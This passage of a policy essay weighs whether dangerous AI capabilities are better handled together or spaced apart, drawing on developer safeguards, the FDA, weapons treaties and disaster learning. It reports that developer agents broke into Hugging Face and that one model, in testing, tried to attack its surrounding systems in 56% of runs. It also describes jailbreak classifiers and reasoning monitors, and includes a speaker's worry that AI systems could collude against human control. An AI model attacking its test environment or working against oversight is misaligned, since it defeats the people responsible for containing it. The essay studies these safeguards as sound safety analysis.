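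The people who decide may gain much less of that value. A company may not bear the full cost of a disaster that its model causes, and voters may not reward politicians for preventing one. Protection worth 150 to society could be worth only 40 to a company's managers or a parliament, in which case bundling might help after all.

Developers and lawmakers have not waited for a second dangerous capability before acting. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached any of the thresholds, and both OpenAI and Anthropic added strong safeguards in 2025 because of biological risks alone. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a month before OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking. This looks like the second row of the table, or the first row with foresight.

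### What the companies reused for hacking

OpenAI and Anthropic both built safeguards against biological misuse first and against hacking afterwards, so their experience shows how much carried over.

OpenAI reused its procedure for biology when it had to respond to Astra's hacking ability. For biology, the company had planned stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. It said it was "applying the same principle" to hacking. Some of the measures were different, but the company already had a definition of the danger and a rule about what to do next.

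In October 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It planned to organise monitoring like a flowchart, so that it could add new AI models or steps of analysis as threats changed. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with *classifiers* (separate AI systems that detect misuse) for both hacking and biology. When they detect a forbidden request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. The same fallback covers attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model and, according to Anthropic's system card, work on building frontier AI models.

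Anthropic modelled the hacking classifiers on those it had already developed. They work in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. But Anthropic had to train the hacking classifiers on new data. It collected harmful conversations about hacking, then added variations that imitated likely jailbreaks, as well as attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these would allow widespread abuse. On one test of software exploitation, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

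The new classifiers also needed their own testing. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock the model for almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Evidence that a biology filter resists jailbreaks would not have shown whether a hacking filter does too, and far more people have a financial motive to get past a hacking filter.

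Vetted access carried over least from one capability to another. Security professionals need to find flaws before attackers do, so a company that blocks all hacking also blocks the defenders. Anthropic therefore gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. It planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the hacking safeguards left on. Separate programmes duplicate some administration, but they are sensible, because being a genuine vaccine researcher is little reason to be trusted with hacking tools. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

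A model that is good at hacking might also break out of the system in which it is being trained or tested, and filters on a public product cannot prevent that. OpenAI isolated those systems, restricted their access to networks, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it. It held back one large training run until 28 August 2026, when the new requirements were in place. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it also built a test that gives models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

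| Protection | How far it carried over from biology to hacking |
|---|---|
| Thresholds and review procedure | Almost entirely |
| Security against theft of weights | Largely, since the same controls protect all of a model's abilities, though OpenAI strengthened them for Astra |
| Classifiers | The design carried over, but the training data and testing were new |
| Vetted access | Little, since each field needs its own vetting |
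| Isolation of training and testing | Little, since the biology safeguards mainly dealt with outsiders |

Neither company says what this work cost, so outsiders can't calculate how much less the second set of safeguards cost because it came after the first. But the new work was clearly more than a formality, and in the worked example even a modest extra cost per hazard cancelled the benefit of bundling.

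The savings may be smaller still for more advanced capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers guard against new biological and chemical weapons with "similar measures" to those for known weapons, but strong enough to stop well-funded groups. For automated AI research, it recommends the same measures at that higher standard, plus controls on the company's own staff, including the chief executive. Even if developers reused a design, they would still have to do substantial work to meet the higher standard. Anthropic plans ambitious research projects just to find ways of protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.

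### One process for several risks

Institutions may carry over to new hazards more completely than technical safeguards do, because many of their duties are the same whatever the hazard. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns, and both provisions are as useful for hacking risks as for biological ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, names four *systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers that sign the Code assess all four through one process. A developer's framework published by METR (2025) covers the same four risks and gives an example of such a process. The developer identifies the risks relevant to a model and decides whether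 each is acceptable. If one is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The same steps would work for a fifth risk. However, the framework defines separate levels of capability for each risk, so experts in each field still have to work out at what level a capability becomes dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a similar arrangement for government, in which one agency would oversee developers on four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. A legislature that created the agency because of one risk would not need to create another agency for the next one.

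A company that has a general process might not use it for every hazard. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, and Mowshowitz calls it "odd" that the company's risk report leaves hacking out too. Anthropic does set two tiers of hacking thresholds in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53. In the first tier, a model gives useful help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. In the second, it conducts whole operations alone and develops new methods.

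Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the first tier but still blocked hacking in the public version because the model had done so well in tests. The company's technical safeguards therefore extended to hacking even though its main policy did not, and a framework written for a law covered part of what the policy left out.

### How the FDA took on new hazards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a longer-running test of whether an institution built for one hazard can take on others. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in the United States. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress also required proof that drugs work. In 1976,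 after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device injured many women, Congress required approval before sale for the riskiest medical devices.

This was an example of transfer. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the US market by using the powers of the 1938 law to demand more evidence of safety. A law that Congress passed because of a poisonous solvent protected people from a drug that harmed unborn children. Congress did not need to create a new agency in 1962 or 1976 either. In the worked example's terms, the danger from unsafe drugs was worth 150, which justified the set-up cost by itself, and Congress could use the existing agency and its powers for the later hazards.

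The extensions still took a lot of work. The 1962 standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938, so the agency had to organise a review of more than 3,000 products, which took about two decades. Devices needed a different system because they range from tongue depressors to pacemakers. The 1976 law sorted them into three classes by risk and reserved the strictest review for the riskiest class. A government committee had recommended such a system in 1970, but Congress took six years to act even though a suitable agency already existed.

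The 1938 law had covered medical devices, but the FDA could generally act against a dangerous one only after it was on sale. Lawmakers had put drugs and devices into one law but aimed its strongest protection at the hazard that had just killed people. Bundling hazards into one law may therefore do little about those that lawmakers do not yet understand.

The gaps between these laws were 24 and 14 years. The FDA's growth is good evidence that an institution can take on new hazards over decades, but poor evidence that it could handle hazards arriving seven months apart, as biology and hacking capabilities did at OpenAI.

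### Institutions that fit too closely or decay

The FDA's experience with tobacco shows how an institution can be too closely tailored to the first hazards it handles. In 1996, the agency tried to regulate cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. But its laws required drugs and devices to be safe and effective for their intended use. Cigarettes could not meet that test, so applying the law consistently would have meant banning them, which Congress had shown no sign of wanting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco as it was ordinarily sold. In 2009, Congress passed a separate law that had the FDA regulate tobacco, using the agency's existing expertise but replacing its central test with a different standard.

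A shared safeguard is most likely to fit poorly when hazards do harm in different ways. Governments have negotiated separate treaties for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, for example. When one safeguard covers several hazards, a single fault can also expose people to all of them.

Institutions can also decay between hazards, which could give bundling an advantage even when each hazard is worth 150. Suppose an unused institution loses 10% of its value a year. Restoring it would take about 6 of the original 100 after a gap of seven months, and about 77 after 14 years, the gap between the FDA's second and third laws. If the hazards arrived together, the institution would not need restoring.

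Manufacturers kept sending the FDA new drugs to review, which kept it from decaying in this way. Institutions that wait for rare emergencies are more vulnerable to decay. The United States distributed most of its emergency stock of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. AI classifiers are more like the FDA, since they screen requests every day.

Safeguards become outdated quickly, as do developers' tests. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench, a hacking test, because models do so well on it that it has stopped measuring improvement. OpenAI has to check that its safeguards still stop old jailbreaks and search for new ones. But most of this upkeep would be needed even if dangerous capabilities arrived together. Developers have to update a biology classifier against new jailbreaks for as long as people might misuse biology, whether a hacking capability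 arrives the same week or three years later. Outdated safeguards are a reason to bundle only if the first danger seems to have passed and people stop maintaining their protection against it, and AI's ability to help with biological weapons is unlikely to go away.

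## What happened when dangerous technologies came in clusters before

The hazards the FDA took on came decades apart, but other dangerous technologies have arrived much closer together. Between 1936 and 1945, German chemists discovered nerve agents, physicists discovered nuclear fission, the United States built atomic bombs, Germany fired long-range rockets at cities, and several states ran biological weapons programmes. Governments then tried to control most of these weapons through one institution, failed, and ended up with separate treaties. This is probably the closest precedent for dangerous AI capabilities arriving together, though the timing of a cluster picked in hindsight may be a coincidence.

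### Whether clusters are more than chance

The usual benchmark for coincidence is a *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently of one another at a given average rate. Such events do not arrive evenly. If dangerous technologies arrived at an average of one per decade, the chance of the next one coming within three years of the last would be

1 − e^(−0.3) = 0.26, or 26%.

The chance of four or more in any particular decade would be about 2%, but the chance of four or more in at least one of a century's ten decades would be about 17%. The 17% figure is fairer when someone notices a crowded decade and then asks how unlikely it was, because they have already picked the most crowded of the ten.

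In a Poisson process, the variance of the number of events per year equals the mean. Events cluster, in the statistical sense, if the variance is above the mean, which is called overdispersion. *Negative binomial regression*, a statistics guide, gives two possible causes: the underlying rate may vary, or one event may make the next more likely.

Dangerous technologies are too few to test well for clustering, but economists have tested major innovations of all kinds to see whether bursts of innovation explain the "long waves" of about fifty years that some of them see in economic growth. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, used a list of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. De Groot and Franses (2005) explain in *Cycles in basic innovations* that the list merges two older ones, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the two disagree. It has between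 zero and eight innovations per year.

De Groot and Franses estimate that the rate of innovation also grew by about 1% a year, which multiplies it about ninefold over 213 years. The twentieth century would therefore have more innovations than the eighteenth even if every innovation were independent. Silverberg and Verspagen allowed for this kind of trend and compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so the innovations did cluster more than chance predicts. But the clusters did not come at regular intervals, and Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reports no sign of "knock-on" effects from one burst to the next. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that the evidence supported only the weakest form of the clustering hypothesis.

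Random variation in the rate can still make clusters much more likely. Suppose that half of all decades have a rate of 0.2 dangerous technologies and the other half a rate of 1.8. The average is still one per decade, but the chance of four or more in a decade rises from 1.9% to 5.4%. If nobody can tell in advance which decades will have the higher rate, people can prepare for clusters in general but can't predict when the next one will come.

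These findings depend heavily on which list of innovations is used. Silverberg notes that there is no obvious objective way to decide which innovations are basic, and that their dates are often disputed. The economist Gerhard Mensch, who argued that depressions trigger bursts of innovation, relied on a list that its compilers never meant to be representative. Another researcher combined several lists and counted each innovation once for every list it appeared on. This can produce clusters by itself, because counting every event twice doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

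Patterns are also easy to find in hindsight. De Groot and Franses used the same list as Silverberg and Verspagen and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They had tried 66 cycle lengths and kept those that fitted best, and two of the five were not statistically significant in the combined model. They also note that the lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers, but this doesn't seem to support the theory.

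A list of dangerous technologies would have the same problems. The arrivals look fairly spread out on a list that runs from chlorine gas in 1915 to the hydrogen bomb in 1952, but clustered on one that covers only 1936 to 1945.

Silverberg and Verspagen's test also differs slightly from the AI case, because they looked for clusters of *unrelated* innovations. Silverberg distinguishes these from the swarm of imitations and improvements that may follow a single breakthrough. AI's dangerous capabilities are more like such a swarm, since the same training produces many of them, and they could arrive together even if unrelated inventions never did.

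### The weapons of the 1930s and 1940s

| Technology | Discovery or first serious work | Production or use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | December 1936, Germany | Germany produced them from 1942 but never used them |
| Nuclear fission | December 1938, Germany | US atomic bombs on Japan, August 1945 |
| Long-range rockets | German army research from 1932 | German V-2 attacks from September 1944 |
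| Biological weapons | Japanese programme from the early 1930s | Japanese attacks on Chinese cities from 1940 |

The war did not cause the two scientific discoveries in the table. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he found tabun, the first nerve agent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were doing basic research when they found that neutrons could split uranium. Both would probably have come about when they did, even in a peaceful decade.

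The war did turn them into weapons. The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb and employed more than 100,000 people at a time on the project. No government would have been likely to do that for an unproven idea in peacetime. Germany built a factory that made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. Rockets owed more to rearmament, since the German army was paying for research on them seven years before the war. Bacteriology was already half a century old, but Britain and the United States began serious work on biological weapons only when they feared that their enemies had them. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a US government paper, dates the American chemical programme to the First World War and the biological one to the Second.

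The weapons arrived together mainly because governments at war, or preparing for it, paid for anything that might help them win. The war raised the arrival rate of every kind of weapon at once. Shared science explains much less of the clustering, because insecticide chemistry, nuclear physics, rocket engineering and bacteriology had few ideas in common, although all of them drew on trained scientists and strong industries.

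With AI, the common cause is more on the supply side, because the same training improves several capabilities at once. This makes their arrivals harder to space out. In 1940, a government could have cancelled its rocket programme without slowing its work on nerve agents, but an AI developer can't as easily stop a model from getting better at hacking while it gets better at programming.

Secrecy also meant that the technologies arrived closer together for some people than for others. German officials knew about nerve agents years before anyone knew that an atomic bomb would work. The Allies didn't understand what Germany had until April 1945, when they captured stocks of nerve agents, and the whole world learned of the atomic bomb four months later. Technologies that German scientists had discovered two years apart therefore reached Allied planners almost together.

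### One mandate for every weapon of mass destruction

Diplomats at first treated the new weapons as one problem. *Disarmament Negotiations*, a US government chronology, records that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in December 1945 to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The commission had to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", with inspections to protect states that complied (United Nations, 1946). Although its mandate covered all these weapons together, the commission had to work in separate stages, so that success in each would build confidence for the next.

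The order of those steps became the main dispute. In June 1946, the US representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet draft, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as a convention to prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and the controls afterwards.

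Each sequence would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The commission backed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no such system could work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

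The breadth of the mandate probably did not cause this failure. The commission spent nearly all its time on atomic energy, and it would have run into the same dispute if that had been its only task. But the broad mandate did delay work on chemical and biological weapons, because atomic energy, the hardest problem on the list, came first. Governments took another 26 years to agree on a treaty against possessing either type of weapon.

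The official definition of weapons of mass destruction comes from a second UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to decide which weapons fell outside its remit. According to Time's *Armaments*, the US adviser Franklin Lindsay suggested an early definition based on scale alone, which would have counted anything that could do as much damage to people and property as an epidemic or a natural disaster. In August 1948, the commission settled on a list instead: atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects.

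The category "weapons of mass destruction" groups weapons by how much harm they do, which is of little use in working out how to control them. Atomic bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and unusual factories to make. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and a biological weapon can start from a small culture in a laboratory that also makes vaccines. An inspector who knew how to measure uranium would be of little help in finding anthrax grown in a brewery. The category also leaves out rockets, although they became far more dangerous once they could carry nuclear warheads.

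The category has worked better for rules that don't depend on how a weapon works. In its report for 1969, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969), the main international forum for arms control talks, included a draft treaty to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction off the sea-bed. Such a rule needs no separate chapter for each weapon, and governments opened the treaty for signature in 1971. (It also helped that few governments badly wanted to put weapons there.)

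### The argument over splitting

Chemical and biological weapons already shared a treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but it was weak. It banned the first use of these weapons in war but not their development, testing or production (Meselson, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, 1969). Many countries also reserved the right to stop observing it if an enemy broke it (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025).

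In August 1968, Britain proposed a new treaty on biological weapons alone, in a working paper listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. A full draft followed in July 1969. According to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the minister responsible told the UK Parliament that it would ban production and possession as well as use, and described it as a step towards eliminating both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both and submitted their own draft.

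The British argument was mainly about speed. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1970), Britain's Lord Chalfont called a separate agreement on biological weapons the most promising way to make early progress. He urged the committee to take every opportunity, even one that looked marginal beside the goal of complete disarmament. Biological weapons were easier to give up because most governments doubted their military value. They might infect the attacker's own side, and they were a poor means of retaliation.

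Chemical weapons were harder because armies had used them and held large stocks, and governments could not agree on what counted as one. The United States was using tear gas in Vietnam, and Chalfont told the same meeting that Britain considered CS, a modern tear gas, to be outside the Geneva Protocol.

The United States had meanwhile separated chemical and biological weapons in its own planning. In 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. That November, President Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept a chemical arsenal. If officials had insisted on one policy for both, the United States might well have kept its biological weapons because the military wanted to keep its chemical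 ones.

Poland's deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, gave the case against splitting in April 1970. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1970) contains several distinct arguments:

- Biological weapons were unlikely to be used, while chemical agents were already in use in Vietnam. Splitting the problem therefore dealt with the less urgent half first.
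- A treaty that left chemical weapons out would indirectly excuse their continued use, and would weaken a protocol that had covered both since 1925.
- Technical differences proved too much. Biological weapons also differ from one another, and nobody wanted a separate convention for each type.
- Most members of the committee preferred to treat the two together, and Winiewicz thought both were ready for a decision.

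The first of these arguments is the best. If negotiators always take the easiest agreement available, they may remove the weapons that nobody wanted and leave the ones that armies use. The argument about technical differences is weaker, because Britain only needed to show that this difference stood in the way of agreement, not that every difference justifies a treaty.

### What the two treaties achieved

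On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare* records the British government's hope that progress on biological weapons would make it possible to move on to chemical ones. That November, a minister told Parliament that the new draft included a promise to continue negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith (Hansard, 1971). The draft left out some of what Britain had wanted, including an express ban on use and a way to bring complaints of use to the UN Secretary-General, according to another answer in Hansard (1971).

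| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes, of declared military and industrial sites |
| Suspected violations | Complaint to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto | Short-notice inspection at another member's request |
| Permanent staff | None until a unit of three after 2006 | An inspectorate and support staff of about 500 |

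The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, which did not provide for inspections. It created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and came to employ tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. The lack of inspections had not worried one speaker in the House of Lords, who believed that only the United States had held a stockpile and that it had already promised to destroy it (Hansard, 1972). In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

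A joint treaty would probably have been no better at the time. Under the joint draft that Winiewicz defended, complaints would also have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself. The Soviet government did not accept mandatory inspections on its territory until the later 1980s. The violation is therefore strong evidence against leaving verification out of a treaty, but much weaker evidence against splitting the weapons into separate treaties.

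The split between the chemical and biological weapons treaties may have done more harm later. Under a joint treaty, the inspectorate that governments eventually agreed on for chemical weapons might have covered biological ones too. Instead, negotiators spent years on a separate inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The chemical system has been available as a model for almost thirty years, but the biological convention still has no inspection system. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that an effective convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those of the chemical treaty, but they think it is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

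A joint treaty can't be finished until its hardest part is. Counting from the British proposal of 1968, the biological treaty took about four years and the chemical one about 25. If negotiators had insisted on doing both together, and each had taken just as long, there would have been no ban on possessing biological weapons until 1993. Difficulties over biological inspections might have delayed the joint treaty further.

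Winiewicz's warning about chemical weapons also proved partly right. Iraq used tabun against Iran in 1984, 48 years after tabun was discovered and 12 years after the biological treaty. It is hard to say whether the split delayed the chemical treaty. Large stockpiles and the Soviet refusal of inspections would have obstructed a joint treaty too, but governments that had already signed one agreement may have felt less pressure to finish the other.

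### Shared arrival and shared institutions

Past cases give some support to sharing institutions across hazards, mostly for tasks that are the same for each hazard. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) describes a mechanism, endorsed by the Security Council and General Assembly in 1988, that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate the alleged use of either chemical or biological weapons. In either case, investigators have to reach the site, interview witnesses, collect samples and send them to laboratories. In 2013, a UN team used the mechanism to confirm that someone had used the nerve agent sarin in Syria. Routine factory inspection has carried over much less between chemical and biological weapons. Similarly, AI developers' review procedures carried over from biology to hacking better than their filters did.

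None of this shows whether it is better for hazards to *arrive* together. Governments negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together for decades, although large-scale chemical warfare began in 1915 and most state biological programmes came later. Nerve agents and nuclear fission appeared two years apart, but international inspections of nuclear materials began about forty years before those of chemical weapons. How closely the weapons arrived seems to have had little influence on which of them shared an institution, so there was little chance for a bundled arrival to produce its supposed savings on set-up costs.

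It is also only one cluster, and the Second World War and the Cold War affected every part of it. The war sped up the weapons' development and left two rival powers to negotiate over them, so things might have gone much better if the weapons had arrived together in a calmer period. The same rivalry might also have ruined the talks even if the weapons had arrived twenty years apart. AI development could involve a similar rivalry without the technical differences that separated these weapons. Securing one model's weights protects all its capabilities from theft at once, whereas securing uranium does not prevent anyone from making a nerve agent such as tabun.

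## The case for spacing: learning from incidents

A gap between two dangerous capabilities helps people only if they learn something during it. In the usual account they learn from an incident, which requires six links to hold:

1. An incident happens.
2. People survive it, with enough of society intact to respond.
3. People notice it.
4. Investigators identify its cause.
5. People act on the finding before the next capability arrives.
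6. The lesson transfers to that capability.

Suppose each link holds with a probability of 80%, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.8⁶ = 0.26, or 26%.

In the earlier example of two risky capabilities, learning from the first raised the chance of avoiding both catastrophes from 72% to 81%. If people have a 26% chance of learning from the first, the chance of avoiding both rises to only about 74%.

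Spacing mainly affects the fifth link. If the next capability arrives within one response time, that link almost certainly breaks. A longer gap also gives investigators more time, but it doesn't make an incident more survivable or its lesson more widely useful. Even if an unlimited gap made the other four links certain, the chain would hold only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

If each incident had an independent 26% chance of producing a useful lesson, three incidents would produce at least one about 60% of the time. But a company that ignores one warning is probably more likely to ignore the next, which would lower that figure. People can also learn without any incident. OpenAI and Anthropic added their biology safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, so the chain leaves out part of the value of a gap.

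### Practising on weak versions of a problem

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a case for learning from small failures. Many proposed safety measures are meant to keep the world out of a dangerous state. Narayanan worries that if such a measure fails, it fails suddenly, and people have to face the full problem without practice. He argues that if weak models spread first, people can build an "immune system" against small versions of the problem and strengthen it as the models improve.

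Cotra doubts two of the assumptions behind this. The first is that defenders will win if they get enough practice. Powerful AI systems with goals of their own might work together against human control, in which case people could not rely on some systems to keep the others in check. The second is that there will be a clear warning in time. Companies might use their best systems mainly for AI research, so outsiders would see few weak versions before a strong one.

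Narayanan accepts that he is making both assumptions. He thinks that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He also says he would change his mind on much of this if companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to AI.

Cotra then asks what should happen if the first proper trial found that AI could already talk school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather tighten the checks on people who order DNA than pause AI development. But he could support some kind of pause if the evidence were compelling and downloadable models were too far behind for attackers to use them instead.

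OpenAI gives a similar argument for releasing models in stages. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to imagine human-level AI arriving at a single sudden moment. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why the company at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and tries to learn from each before building the next, so it holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

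Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, objects to the second link. It argues that if there is a decent chance that an AI system would kill everyone, its developers should wait until they know how to build it safely, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

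*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company learned from a model's unexpected failures. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. But it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Narayanan and OpenAI argue for gradualness, meaning that people face weak hacking capabilities before strong ones. Their argument supports spacing only if experience with hacking also helps people handle other dangerous capabilities, such as automated AI research. Evidence from other fields can help show how far the lessons from one kind of event apply to others.

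### Floods and droughts

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of events, each consisting of two floods or two droughts in the same area, on average 16 years apart. It scores how much the size of the event, the number of people and assets exposed, their vulnerability and the resulting harm changed from the first event to the second.

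People usually learned from the first event. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs, sometimes because governments had introduced better warnings. Harm fell in 20 pairs. In ten of these the second event was simply smaller, but in eight it was about the same size, and vulnerability had fallen in all eight.

Learning was much less effective against larger events. The second event was larger in 18 pairs, and harm rose in 11 of these and fell in only two. In seven of the 18, the second event was much larger, probably beyond anything local people had experienced, and harm rose in six and fell in none.

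| Pair | Second event compared with the first | Damage in the first | Damage in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta floods, 2007 and 2013 | Smaller | €1.3 billion | €0.76 billion |
| Central European droughts, 2003 and 2015 | Smaller | €17.1 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Danube floods, 2002 and 2013 | Somewhat larger | €4 billion | €2.32 billion |
| Barcelona floods, 1995 and 2018 | Somewhat larger | €33.6 million | €3.5 million |
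| Malmö floods, 2014 and a few years earlier | Much larger | €6 million | €66 million |

Kreibich and colleagues suggest two reasons. Levees, reservoirs and sewers stop working beyond a certain limit, as Malmö's sewers did in 2014. People also tend to prepare for disasters of the size they remember. Some protection even increases the danger, because a levee can encourage people to build houses behind it.

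The two successes against larger floods, on the Danube and in Barcelona, took a lot of time and money. Governments spent about €3.6 billion on the Danube catchment in the 11 years between its floods. AI developers may have only months between one level of a capability and the next, although they can change software much faster than a government can build a levee.

These 45 pairs are not a random sample, and the scores involved some judgement. They are good evidence that lessons often fail against a larger event of the same kind, such as the step from High to Critical hacking. But each pair consists of two floods or two droughts, so they cannot show whether lessons carry over to a different kind of danger.

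### Airlines and rockets

Airlines offer a better test of whether lessons reach new kinds of failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and measured how varied the causes were with the formula

−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

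where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within accidents predicted about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make an airline look for deeper problems. At one airline, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. The airline eventually traced both mistakes to pressure to leave on time.

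Airlines learned much less from repetition. Past accidents from one cause did not reduce later accidents from that cause, except where each accident had only one cause. Greater variety of causes also predicted fewer errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and maintenance staff, but not fewer equipment faults or air traffic control errors. Lessons from one kind of human error therefore seem to have helped prevent other kinds within the airline, but not equipment faults or errors outside it.

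This result complicates the argument for spacing. If varied incidents reveal deeper causes, two different incidents close together might teach people more than a single incident studied alone. That would favour bundling small failures, provided people survived and had time to investigate them.

Rockets fail more often than airliners, so rocket makers have had more failures to learn from. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, 426 of the launches failed, and organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

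If lessons kept fading at the same rate, organisations would retain about 93% of a failure's lesson after seven months, the gap between OpenAI's biology and hacking thresholds. They would retain about 14% after 17 years, the gap between the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Investigators found that both losses were preventable for similar reasons, according to UT Austin (2016). Forgetting is therefore a serious problem for gaps of decades, but probably a minor one for gaps of months.

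Lessons carry over only partly to new designs. The Space Review reports that experienced companies failed about a third of the time when they first launched a new rocket. That is far worse than the 9% failure rate across all the launches in Madsen and Desai's data, but novice companies only got their failure rate down to a third on their third launch. Even that rate may understate the novices' risk, because many did not survive their early failures. A NASA paper, *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, adds that new rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than formal risk assessments predicted. People who have learned to fly one rocket safely may therefore be overconfident about the next.

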